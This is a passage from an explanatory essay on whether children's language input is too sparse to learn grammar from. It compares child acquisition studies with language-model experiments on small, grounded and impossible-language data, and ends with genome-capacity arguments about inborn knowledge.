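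2. Questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", which would count against the first-auxiliary rule, are too rare for every child to hear enough of them. Adults seldom correct children's grammar either.
3. All children nevertheless learn the main-clause rule.
4. A learner with no preference among the rules that fit could not reliably arrive at the same one.
5. Children must therefore be born with a preference for structure-dependent rules.

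Even if the first four steps are right, the inborn preference might not be specific to language. People also break plans and tunes into parts within parts, so a general tendency to look for nested structure might be enough. Yang and colleagues state the stronger conclusion that nativists usually intend, that the preference is specific to language.

### Do children ever try the wrong rule?

In a debate published in 1980, Chomsky said that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering a sentence that shows which of the two rules is correct, and would still use the correct one the first time they needed it. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this on 30 children aged three to five. An experimenter gave them prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" (Jabba was a Star Wars doll). According to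 Legate and Yang, no child said anything like "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

The children made many other mistakes. Yang and colleagues put the children's success rate at 38% up to the age of about four and a half, and 80% after that. *Teaching the unlearnable* (Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery, 2020) reports that children of six or seven still got only about 65% right in a later study. A common mistake is to say "is" twice, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The "is" at the front could be a copy of either auxiliary, so the mistake doesn't show which rule the child is using. Crain and Nakayama examined the children's errors in a second experiment and concluded that children never consider the first-auxiliary rule.

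Children may avoid the telltale error for other reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested to Crain and Nakayama that children may be reluctant to move words out of a clause that repeats something the listener already knows, as clauses like "who is tall" often do. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) point out in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* that simple neural networks also avoid the error, by using surface patterns in their input. "Who is" is common in English and "who watching" is very rare, so a learner that only tracked pairs of words could avoid the mistake without knowing what a clause is. But Yang and colleagues note that such learners fail on other types of sentence. The children's behaviour is therefore good evidence that they don't use the first-auxiliary rule, but weaker evidence that they were born knowing a better one.

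### How often the deciding sentences occur

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, checked whether the deciding sentences are as rare as Chomsky said. They found one after looking through only 15 questions in the *Wall Street Journal*. They also cite William Blake's line "Did He who made the lamb make thee?", which many English children used to hear. In one recorded session with a two-year-old called Nina, they found three examples, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

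Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. By Hart and Risley's figures, a child in a family on public assistance hears 10 million words by age three. At four words each, that is 2.5 million utterances, of which about 750,000 are questions. If 1% of those questions are of the relevant kind, the child hears 7,500 of them. Pullum and Scholz accepted that this estimate might be ten times too high, but asked why 750 would not be enough.

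Legate and Yang replied that the session with three examples had more examples than any other session with Nina. They counted the examples in all of her sessions and in recordings of another child, Adam. Ambridge and colleagues cite a much larger search by Brian MacWhinney.

| Speech to children | Amount | Deciding yes/no questions | Deciding questions with "where", "what" and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
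| Nina | 46,499 sentences | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 sentences | 0 | 4 |
| MacWhinney's search | About 3 million utterances | 1 | Hundreds |

These recordings contain almost no yes/no questions of the kind Chomsky had in mind. Deciding questions that begin with words like "where" make up 0.03% of the sentences in Nina's recordings. At that rate, the child Pullum and Scholz describe would hear about 750 of them by age three, or roughly five a week. This matches their cautious estimate, so the two sides disagree more about how many deciding sentences a child needs than about how many a child hears.

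To find out how many examples are enough, Legate and Yang looked at another rule that children learn at about age three, that English sentences need a subject. Younger children often leave the subject out, as in "Want juice". The evidence for the rule comes from sentences like "There is a cat", in which "there" fills the subject's place without referring to anything. These make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. Children learn a rule of Dutch and German word order at around the same age, and the evidence for it also comes to 1.2%. French children learn another rule by 18 months, and the evidence for it appears in 7% of sentences. If learning a rule by age three takes 1.2%, the 0.03% is 40 times too little.

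The comparison assumes that the rules are equally hard to learn and that children learn each one only from direct examples. It also assumes that children know the question rule at three, although many three-year-olds still can't produce the questions correctly. But a few more years of listening would only double or triple the number of examples, which doesn't make up for a factor of 40.

Even after hearing deciding sentences, a child could still think that moving any auxiliary is fine, because those sentences show only that speakers can move the main clause's auxiliary. Pullum and Scholz, who credit this point to the linguist Robert Freidin, add that if deciding sentences are as rare as Chomsky says, some adults could have learned the wrong rule without anybody noticing. They claim only that nativists had not done the counting needed to show that children need inborn help to learn grammar,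 not that children learn it without such help.

### What a general learner can find in speech

The main alternative to nativism is statistical learning, in which children learn from regularities in the input using mechanisms that are not specific to language. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, including "golatu" and "daropi", in random order. The voice was flat and left no pauses, so the only clue to where a word ended was how often one syllable followed another.

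Each word occurred 45 times and never twice in a row. The syllable "la" followed "go" all 45 times, so the transitional probability, which is the chance of a syllable given the one before it, was 45/45, or 1. Each of the other three words followed "golatu" about 15 times. The transitional probability from "tu" to "da", which begins one of those words, was therefore about 15/45, or one third. A learner who notices this drop in probability can tell that a word has ended.

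The infants then heard some of the words and some strings that straddled a word boundary, such as "tudaro". On average, they listened to the straddling strings for almost a second longer, which suggests that those strings sounded less familiar. But the words had occurred about three times as often, so the infants might have been responding only to frequency. In a 1998 follow-up, the same researchers made the words and the straddling strings equally common, and infants still told them apart.

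A learner that can find words may still be unable to find a sentence's main clause. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, a 2011 paper by Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier, studied grammar using a Bayesian learner, a program that judges each hypothesis by how simple it is and how well it predicts the data. They gave it speech addressed to a child named Adam, with each word replaced by its part of speech. The program compared grammars that treat a sentence as a string of words with grammars that build it out of phrases within phrases.

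A Bayesian learner can reject a grammar that allows too much, even if nobody points out an error. Suppose one grammar allows 1,000 sentence patterns and another allows 2,000, all equally likely within each grammar, and both allow everything heard so far. The stricter grammar gives each of those sentences twice the probability, so after 20 sentences the evidence favors it by a factor of about a million.

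With only a small sample of Adam's input, the program selected a plain list of sentence patterns. With more input, it selected the phrase-based grammar, partly because one description of a noun phrase can be reused everywhere noun phrases occur. This grammar also allowed complex questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", although none had appeared in the data. However, the program could represent both kinds of grammar from the start, and the researchers supplied most of the candidates. The result shows that ordinary speech to a child favors phrase structure for a learner able to consider it, but it doesn't explain how a child would come up with phrase structure.

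### Learning from related sentences

The Bayesian learner relied on indirect evidence, meaning sentences that bear on a rule without being examples of it. Ambridge and colleagues propose a simple way children could use such evidence. From questions like "Is the bird cleaning?", a child learns a pattern with a slot for a thing and a slot for an action. From phrases like "the bird who's sad", the child learns a way to describe a thing. By putting such a description in the slot for a thing, the child can form "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" without ever having heard a question of that form.

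Both ingredients occur in ordinary speech. Recordings of 12 two- and three-year-olds contain about 1,300 questions of the simple form, but only 17 descriptions of the narrowest matching kind, such as "the one who's being silly". The count of descriptions would be much larger if it included looser matches, such as "the one that you like", which children may also learn from.

Ambridge and colleagues tried to test the idea by training 122 children aged four to six over five sessions. All of them practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", while the other half practised phrases like "the sad bird". The main result was that the two groups then did about equally well at forming complex questions. Children who had practised the longer phrases were less likely to say "is" twice and more likely to get the first question right. Many of the children seem to have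 known how to form complex questions already, so the experiment was a poor test of how they had learned.

Researchers can control a language model's training text much more tightly than a child's input. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and broke up every phrase in which a noun had two or more modifiers. Models trained on this text could see "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never "two fluffy dogs". They still assigned a higher probability to the normal order than to the reverse, as in "fluffy two dogs", in 70% to 76% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

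This is good evidence that a general learner can work out an order it has never seen. But the models were trained on adult text, with up to 40 passes over it. Their preferences were also strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", while people's are usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The models may therefore have learned the normal order in a different way.

### Tests with a child's amount of text

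A model's success counts against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument only if the model had no important help that children lack. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that the model must have no built-in knowledge of grammar and must see no more examples of a construction than a child would. Leading commercial models don't qualify, since they train on trillions of words, probably including linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences. If a model that met both conditions succeeded, it would show that a general learner can acquire the construction, but not that children acquire it the same way.

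In an early test in 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two types of neural network on 9.6 million words from recordings of conversations with children. When the networks turned statements into questions, the results fitted the incorrect first-auxiliary rule better than the correct main-clause rule.

In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested the same networks on harder constructions, such as "I know who Ann met yesterday and will visit tomorrow", where "who" is the object of both verbs. English doesn't allow "I know who Ann met yesterday and will visit Tom tomorrow", where "who" is the object of only the first verb. Bazin and colleagues report that the networks did hardly better than chance on such constructions.

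Yang and colleagues built a broader test, PoSH-Bench, around four constructions that nativists often cite:

- **Question formation** is the rule for questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?"
- **Islands** are parts of a sentence that a question word can't come out of. For example, English doesn't allow "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding** determines what words like "herself" refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it has to be the girl.
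- **Wanna** can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", meaning "Who do you want to laugh?"

About three-quarters of the training text was transcribed speech and subtitles, and the rest was simple writing. Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that gave direct evidence about question formation and binding, but could not identify any for islands or "wanna". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested them on minimal pairs, as in BabyLM. They also tested a much simpler program, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting strings of words in the training text. Guessing would score 50%.

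| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | Word counting, 10 million words | Word counting, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 45.3% | 43.1% |
| Wanna | 77.7% | 84.9% | 77.4% | 74.6% |
| Average | 63.6% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 59.0% |

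Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about these constructions from as few as 10 million words. But at that size they score only about three points higher than a word-counting program that doesn't represent phrases and uses at most the previous four words. The evidence is stronger at 50 million words, where the transformers lead by ten points and have learned something about binding that the word-counting program hasn't. On question formation, the most famous of the four constructions, they do worse than that program at both sizes.

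Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate didn't consistently help. At 50 million words, the score for question formation was 54.1% with it and 53.8% without. Yang and colleagues' filter had matched about 0.2% of sentences, or roughly 14,000 in a text of that length. Some were false matches, because they designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little. Still, even Pullum and Scholz's higher estimate was only 7,500 examples by age three. A shortage of direct evidence doesn't seem to be the main problem for this kind of learner.

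Children appear to learn faster. In earlier studies, their accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers reached 73.1% when trained on 100 million words. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the children had to speak or act out sentences, while the models only chose between two.

Yang and colleagues also tried to help small transformers learn from 10 million words. One version was first trained on strings of opening and closing brackets, to help it learn nested structure. Another weighted words by how closely they were related in the grammar of the sentence. A third started with a short memory that lengthened during training, as a child's does with age.

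The grammar-based version did best on general tests of grammar, followed by the versions with a growing memory. On the four disputed constructions, the gains were smaller and less consistent. The grammar-based version improved at question formation and binding, while combining brackets with a growing memory helped with islands. These results give nativism little support, because none of the built-in preferences reliably made up for the shortage of text. But three attempts with one small model can't rule out that children are born with different constraints from the ones tested.

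### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that models such as ChatGPT show grammar can be learned without inborn rules. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald also see language models as evidence against the need for inborn grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), they argue that linguists should use the models to study how people learn and process language.

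Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi that language models are poor theories of the human mind, partly because they don't separate how probable a sentence is from whether it is grammatical. A rare sentence can still be correct. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied instead that the puzzle was always how children learn from so little, and that a model that needs several orders of magnitude more data doesn't solve it. They compared learning about children from language models to learning about birds from aeroplanes.

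Piantadosi's argument succeeds against the view that no amount of text could teach grammar to a general learner. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is only about the amount and kind of language a child hears, so results from a model trained on trillions of words can't refute it.

Bazin and colleagues reviewed the models trained on amounts of language closer to a child's and concluded that they don't prove either way whether grammar can be learned without inborn rules. They cite the low scores on rare constructions and a test of whether models are biased toward rules about a sentence's structure or rules about its surface. A structural rule might depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface rule on whether "the" comes before "a". The winner of the 100-million-word track of the 2023 BabyLM challenge was slightly biased toward structural rules, but most of the other entries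 were biased toward surface ones.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as success. Yang and colleagues treat scores above chance as a challenge to the claim that children's input is too poor to learn grammar from, while Bazin and colleagues look for scores near 90%, roughly the level of an individual adult. The higher standard seems better, since word counting alone can score well above chance on some constructions. But failure to meet either standard is weak evidence for inborn rules, because a better learner without them might succeed on the same text.

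### Languages that children could not learn

Chomsky also objects that language models can learn languages no child could. Linguists know of no human language with a grammatical rule that depends on counting words, for example. If a model learns such "impossible languages" as easily as English, it doesn't share children's preferences, and its success with English is little evidence of how children learn it. A learner open to more kinds of language also has more possibilities to rule out, so it should generally need more data.

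In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others moved a marker that belonged with the verb to a fixed distance after it. GPT-2 learned real English better than the altered versions. Futrell and Mahowald take such results as a sign that models, like infants, learn real languages more easily.

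*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on ordinary English, 1.63 when negation depended on whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words, and 1.81 when the sentences ran backwards. Reversing a sentence doesn't change how much information it contains, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions. The higher loss on reversed sentences must come from how GPT-2 learns or how the experiment trained it.

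*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) questions what Kallini's experiment tests. It argues that the languages GPT-2 had trouble learning were more complex or more random, so almost any learner would struggle with them. It adds that models easily learned several other impossible languages that children supposedly could not learn.

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites Tim Hunter's objection that the experiment didn't compare counting rules with rules based on phrases. That comparison matters most for Chomsky's claim. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because linguists have no solid theory of what makes a language impossible.

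Experiments with more languages have weakened the original result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on its impossible variants, though by less for some variants that only shuffled nearby words. But across languages, some impossible variants were no harder for GPT-2 than some real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that GPT-2 often learned the impossible variant more easily than the real language.

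Comparing a real language with an impossible version of a different one is a severe test, since languages differ in many ways that affect how predictable their text is. Comparisons within a language are fairer, but they still don't consistently favor real languages. The evidence about people is also indirect, because nobody has raised a child on an impossible language. Some researchers rely instead on brain scans, which suggest that people process possible and impossible languages in different brain regions.

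### How much text each view predicts

If nativism is right, a general-purpose learner should need more text than a child, because the text has to supply what the child was born with. The original GPT-2 fits this prediction. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words. It scored 79% on PoSH-Bench's question-formation test, while the transformers trained on 50 million words scored 54%. The more recent GPT-5.4 scored over 96%, though Yang and colleagues asked it directly which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities. Even if nativism is right, an AI model could learn grammar from as much text as a child gets, but only if developers can build in the right constraints or have the model learn them from other data first.

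If children learn grammar statistically, a general-purpose learner with no built-in grammar rules should be able to learn it from a child's input. Today's transformers would then be failing because they make poor use of indirect evidence, or because transcripts leave out things that help children learn. If so, better training methods or richer input should raise scores on rare constructions without more words. If years of such improvements did not raise scores on question formation, the case for nativism would be stronger.

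Neither view implies that grammar accounts for much of the text AI companies use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is about 25 trillion words, or roughly a trillion sentences if they are as long as Wikipedia's. Even if deciding questions were as rare as in Nina's recordings, it would contain about 300 million of them. If learning grammar took 100 times as much text as GPT-2 had, that would still be under 3% of DeepSeek's total. Inborn grammar could therefore explain why a child learns to form questions from so few examples, but it can't explain most of the data gap.

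## Do sight, sound and interaction help models learn from less?

A parent who says "ball" to a toddler is usually near a ball, wants the child to do something with it, and notices if the child picks up a shoe instead. Children may need so few words because they hear each one in a real situation, for a purpose, and from someone who responds to them, while a language model gets only text. *Consensus Paper: Situated and Embodied Language Acquisition* notes that talk with children tends to be about the here and now, and that they learn language face to face. It also says there is little evidence on how the body and senses shape word meanings in the youngest children.

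If this explanation is right, a model that gets pictures or feedback along with its words should need fewer words. So far, models have learned some common nouns from video of children's lives, but pictures and feedback have done little to reduce the text they need for anything else.

### One child's view

In the best-known experiment, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on the head of an Australian boy, recorded when he was between 6 and 25 months old (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, 2024). The video provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, containing about 225,000 words. They estimate that it covers about 1% of the boy's waking hours over that period.

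The model uses a vision network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers and a language network to do the same for each utterance. The vision network had already learned to pick out visual patterns from the boy's video, without any words. Training then adjusts the model so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment get similar numbers, while a frame and words from different moments get dissimilar ones.

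Suppose somebody says "throw the ball" in the garden and "where's your ball?" in the kitchen. The two scenes have little in common except a ball, and the two sentences share little except the word "ball", so linking the word to the object helps a model match each sentence to its scene. The model can learn this link without being told what a ball is. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

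The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the boy's videos and having it choose the frame that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 kinds of objects and places, where guessing would give 25%. A version trained on randomly paired frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the model must have learned from what people said while an object was in view.

OpenAI's CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test. This comparison makes the child-trained model look better than it is, because some of the categories were ambiguous enough to lower CLIP's score too. On clean photographs of 64 kinds of objects, CLIP scored 99.4% and the child-trained model 34.7%.

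The model also confused "hand" with "sand", because people mostly talked about the boy's hands when he was playing in sand. A parent could have cleared this up at once by holding up a hand and naming it. Vong and colleagues estimate that the model learned at least as much from one correctly labeled frame as from seven ordinary utterances.

The psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who was not involved, called the work an existence proof in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024). The work shows that children could begin learning words by association, but not that they do. Verbs are also a problem, because when the boy ran, the camera recorded only a shaking picture, which does little to teach the word "run".

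Vong and colleagues list other differences between their model and a real child. The model learned from still frames and written transcripts, and went through the same material many times. It also couldn't act, although it benefited from the boy's choices about what to approach and play with.

### More video and more children

The boy's recordings are part of SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of video from three children. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) used the video without the sound to study how much a network can learn about objects just by watching. In 2024, Orhan and Lake reported that networks trained on 200 hours of one child's video did about 70% as well, on average, as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. So a network can learn a good deal about what things look like from one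 child's video.

The word-learning result also appeared for the other two SAYCam children, though less strongly. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) used software to transcribe all 500 hours of recordings and trained a separate model for each child. On 41 kinds of objects and places, the models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. On photographs with white backgrounds, they scored between 28% and 37%.

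Training on about 3.5 times as much of the original boy's video helped surprisingly little, raising the score on the 22 categories from about 57% to 63%. Vong and Lake think the number of utterances that closely match the picture matters most. The boy's recordings had about 9,300 such utterances, and the other two children's had about 3,500 and 3,200. But the model trained on the recordings with 3,500 scored only two points lower than the boy's model and six points higher than the model trained on the recordings with 3,200, so something else must matter too.

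BabyView is a much larger collection of head-camera video, with 2,701 hours from 51 children in its 2026 release. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the 2,441 hours from 48 children who heard mainly English. It combined a simple word-learning method with different vision networks. With a network trained on 1.7 billion internet images, the model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects. When the network was trained only on the children's video, the score was far lower, roughly in line with the earlier studies.

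Learning which word goes with which object therefore seems fairly easy for a model that already sees well. But the 1.7 billion images are extra data, and a child seeing one image a second would need about 118 years of waking life to see that many. Successive moments of a child's life also look much more alike than photographs from the internet do. Much of the data gap between the model and a child therefore remains in this experiment, but it is now in images rather than words.

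Most of what people said didn't help the model learn the names of objects. Frank and colleagues had Google's Gemini judge whether each utterance referred to something visible, and it picked out 10%. Checks by human raters suggest the true share is about 16%. Training on only the utterances Gemini picked raised accuracy to 88.8%, and removing them from the full set greatly reduced it. A learner who could tell which utterances referred to something visible could ignore about nine in ten, at least for this task. But the model couldn't tell by itself, and Gemini learned to do so from far more data than any child has.

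Children's progress also follows a different curve from the models'. The 2,441 hours are about seven months of waking life. One-year-olds have had more experience than that but recognise few of the 60 objects' names, so in this narrow sense the model with internet-trained vision learns faster than a baby. Children then improve much more steeply during their second year. Frank and colleagues suggest that better memory, attention and social understanding may explain this, but their study doesn't test any of these.

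### A harder test

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) sets up a public challenge based on an earlier release of BabyView, which has 863 hours of video from 31 children. Entrants may not use any other images, text or sound, so they can't use a vision network trained on internet data. The main test has about 3,700 items on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. The test words, including rare ones, come from the model's training text, and guessing would score 50%.

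The researchers trained two common kinds of model on the children's video. One matches pictures to words, as CLIP does, and scored 53.6%. The other writes captions and scored 50.5%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar number of captioned photographs.

The poor match between speech and picture seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers randomly reassigned captions in the photograph set, the picture-matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions shuffled, 61.2% with three quarters shuffled, and 48.8% with all shuffled. But even with three quarters shuffled, the model did much better than on the children's video. The quarter that still matched may have been unusually helpful, because captions are longer than remarks to toddlers and usually name the main things in the picture.

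The table compares these results after the same correction for guessing that I used for the BabyLM scores, because a model that knows nothing would get about a quarter of the four-choice items right by chance.

| Word-learning data | Where the model learned to see | Test | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 hours, one child | The same child's video | Frames from his videos | 61.6% of four-way choices | 49% |
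| 61 hours, one child | The same child's video | Photographs of 64 objects | 34.7% of four-way choices | 13% |
| 2,441 hours, 48 children | 1.7 billion internet images | Photographs of 60 objects | 81.6% of four-way choices | 75% |
| 863 hours, 31 children | The children's video | Words and grammar | 53.6% of two-way choices | 7% |
| Captioned photographs | The same photographs | Words and grammar | 66.5% of two-way choices | 33% |

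The low score on the children's video doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because recognising a crib in a familiar house is much easier than knowing rare words and grammar. Lin and colleagues also tested whether training with pictures improved the language part of a model, which is more relevant to the data gap. A BERT-style network trained only on BabyView's text averaged 72.4% on tests of grammar and word meaning. After further training with pictures, it averaged 71.4%. A GPT-2 network fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. With these methods, pictures did not reduce the amount of text needed.

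### Learning from sound

Head cameras capture only a few hours of a child's week. The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton instead put cameras and microphones in 15 homes. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) modelled data from eight of the children. The project recorded these families for a median of 960 days. Software then picked out speech near the child, leaving 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio per child, containing 6 to 27 million words.

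Each child's model was trained on that child's recordings in order, one day at a time. It first learned to sort sound into units lasting 20 milliseconds, then to predict the next unit from those before it. When it could reliably predict a sequence, it added the sequence to a dictionary. After each day's recordings, it replayed some speech from earlier days, much as sleep is thought to help people consolidate memories.

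The models learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew at about the pace parents reported for their children. They learned far fewer words if they had only part of the recordings or did not go back over earlier speech, according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), who covered the study for the Russian science magazine N+1 when it appeared in *Science* in November.

The close match to the children is not very impressive, because Raviv and colleagues used three settings to account for differences between children, including how much earlier speech the model repeats, while two numbers are enough to describe each child's vocabulary curve. The models also learned words only as familiar strings of sound, with nothing linking "banana" to the fruit, whereas the parents were reporting words their children understood or said.

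The models were trained on speech that software generated by reading the families' transcripts aloud in a clean voice, not on the camera footage or the original audio. This removed background noise, but also each speaker's tone and emphasis. The study therefore suggests that a child's home contains enough speech to learn the sounds of thousands of words, but it doesn't test whether seeing the surroundings or interacting with someone reduces the amount of data a model needs. The team plans to add gestures and facial expressions.

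### Pictures and teachers in BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge has a track for models that learn from images as well as text. In 2025 the organisers supplied about 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models. The only entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on language tasks, compared with 55.8 for the better of the organisers' two models.

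A GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words of text, without images, averaged 55.4. Replacing half the text with captioned images therefore seems to have made almost no difference, though the networks differed. The track's design may also have held scores down. The organisers supplied precomputed image features. Teams could train on the images themselves, but downloading them was cumbersome. Ganescu and colleagues argue that the supplied features may have limited the results. Their own model beat the organisers' by learning how much to rely on the image for each word.

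A separate track, new in 2025, tests whether interacting with a larger model, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, helps a small model learn. The larger model can write corrections or give scores, but the small model has no access to the larger model's internal calculations or word probabilities. The small model may receive at most 100 million words and produce at most 100 million of its own.

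In the organisers' version, the small model continued a passage and Llama rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The small model then learned to prefer the rewrite to its own text. In the winning entry, the small model wrote endings for stories, and Llama scored them for readability, coherence and creativity.

| Model, up to 100 million words | Language tasks | Resemblance to people | Overall |
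|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with Llama's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winning entry, with Llama's scores | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, text only (best overall score) | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The teacher may have made GPT-2 slightly more like people in how it reads and forms words, but it didn't improve the language score. Choosing a better network and training method made a much bigger difference. The organisers conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text.

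This is weak evidence about how children learn from talking with their parents, because a creativity score is very different from a conversation. A toddler who asks for juice and gets milk has a reason to try again, but the small model in these experiments has no such reason, and there is nothing that it and its teacher can look at together.

### Why have the gains been small?

The senses may add little to learning grammar from words, since a picture can't show where "is" belongs in a question, and text-only models already do well on most grammar tests. They are more likely to help with word meanings. Frank and colleagues tested how well a model that used pictures matched people's judgements of which nouns are related. A simple program that learned only from the words in the same recordings matched them better, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.31. But the model that used pictures still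 helped to predict people's judgements after the researchers had allowed for what the words alone could predict, so it had learned something from the pictures that was missing from the words.

Another possibility is that the recordings leave out what matters most. A head camera doesn't record how heavy a cup is, what the child is trying to do with it, or where the child's eyes are pointing. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers to crop video around where each toddler was looking. It found that toddlers' own eye movements helped a model learn to recognise toys. Toddlers look for a long time at things they are holding, which gives a learner many views of one object.

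Other people also provide information that these models don't use. Frank and colleagues cite studies in which toddlers who were more sensitive to gaze and pointing tended to learn words faster, though such toddlers may be ahead in other ways. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds picked the right object for a new name more than 70% of the time. Five minutes later, they did no better than chance at telling the newly named objects apart, unless the experimenter had given them feedback.

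The models may also make poor use of what the recordings do contain. Most models match an utterance to a single frame, but people often talk about something that has just left the picture or is about to enter it. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that follows objects through a short stretch of video and matches the words to any of those objects. Frank and colleagues tried a simpler version, letting their model search the five seconds before and after each utterance, and found some gains, mainly when the model already had good vision.

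The score of 88.8% is the best evidence that the problem lies in the models, because it shows that the recordings contain enough information to learn many common nouns. But that result relied on a vision model trained on internet data and used Gemini to help choose utterances, and nobody has shown that a model could do as well from the recordings alone. There are signs that better methods can help. In 2026 Khai Loong Aw and colleagues trained a model on children's head-camera video with a method designed to pick up how objects affect one another over time, and the model learned how objects behave much more effectively than earlier models had.

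The EgoBabyVLM challenge should help show whether the recordings or the models are the bigger problem. Every entrant has to use the same 863 hours, so a large improvement would have to come from a better method. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the video lacks something children rely on or that nobody has yet found the right way to learn from it.

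## Did evolution supply the missing data?

A language model starts from random parameters, but a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Counting only what people hear and see after birth may therefore leave out most of the data behind their abilities. If evolution did for people what pretraining does for a model, it would be fair to compare a model's trillions of tokens with evolution and childhood combined.

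Zador (2019) makes a version of this argument in *A critique of pure learning*. He describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, natural selection favors animals whose brains suit their surroundings, so the genome slowly comes to reflect regularities in the world. An artificial network has a single training process, which has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns.

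Many animals seem to start life partly trained. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador says people are an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

### What fits in a genome

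In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. DNA uses four chemical letters, so each letter carries two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is 0.75 gigabytes. People have two copies, but these are so similar that the second adds little information.

Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is right if each letter is stored as a whole byte, as in a plain text file, but six of the eight bits then carry no information. He adds that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, which is about 7.5 to 15 megabytes at two bits per letter. The useful part must be larger, because some of the other DNA controls when and where genes are active. But the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, not just the brain.

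Zador estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or at least 100 trillion in total. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take at least about 3,700 trillion bits.

| What is stored | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 2 bits a letter | 0.75 gigabytes | 1 |
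| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters, 1 byte each | 1.6 terabytes | 2,100 |
| A single bit for each synapse | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| List of all the brain's connections | 460 terabytes | 620,000 |

Even with Patel's 3 gigabytes, the list would be about 150,000 times too long. But the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table showing which pairs are connected would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

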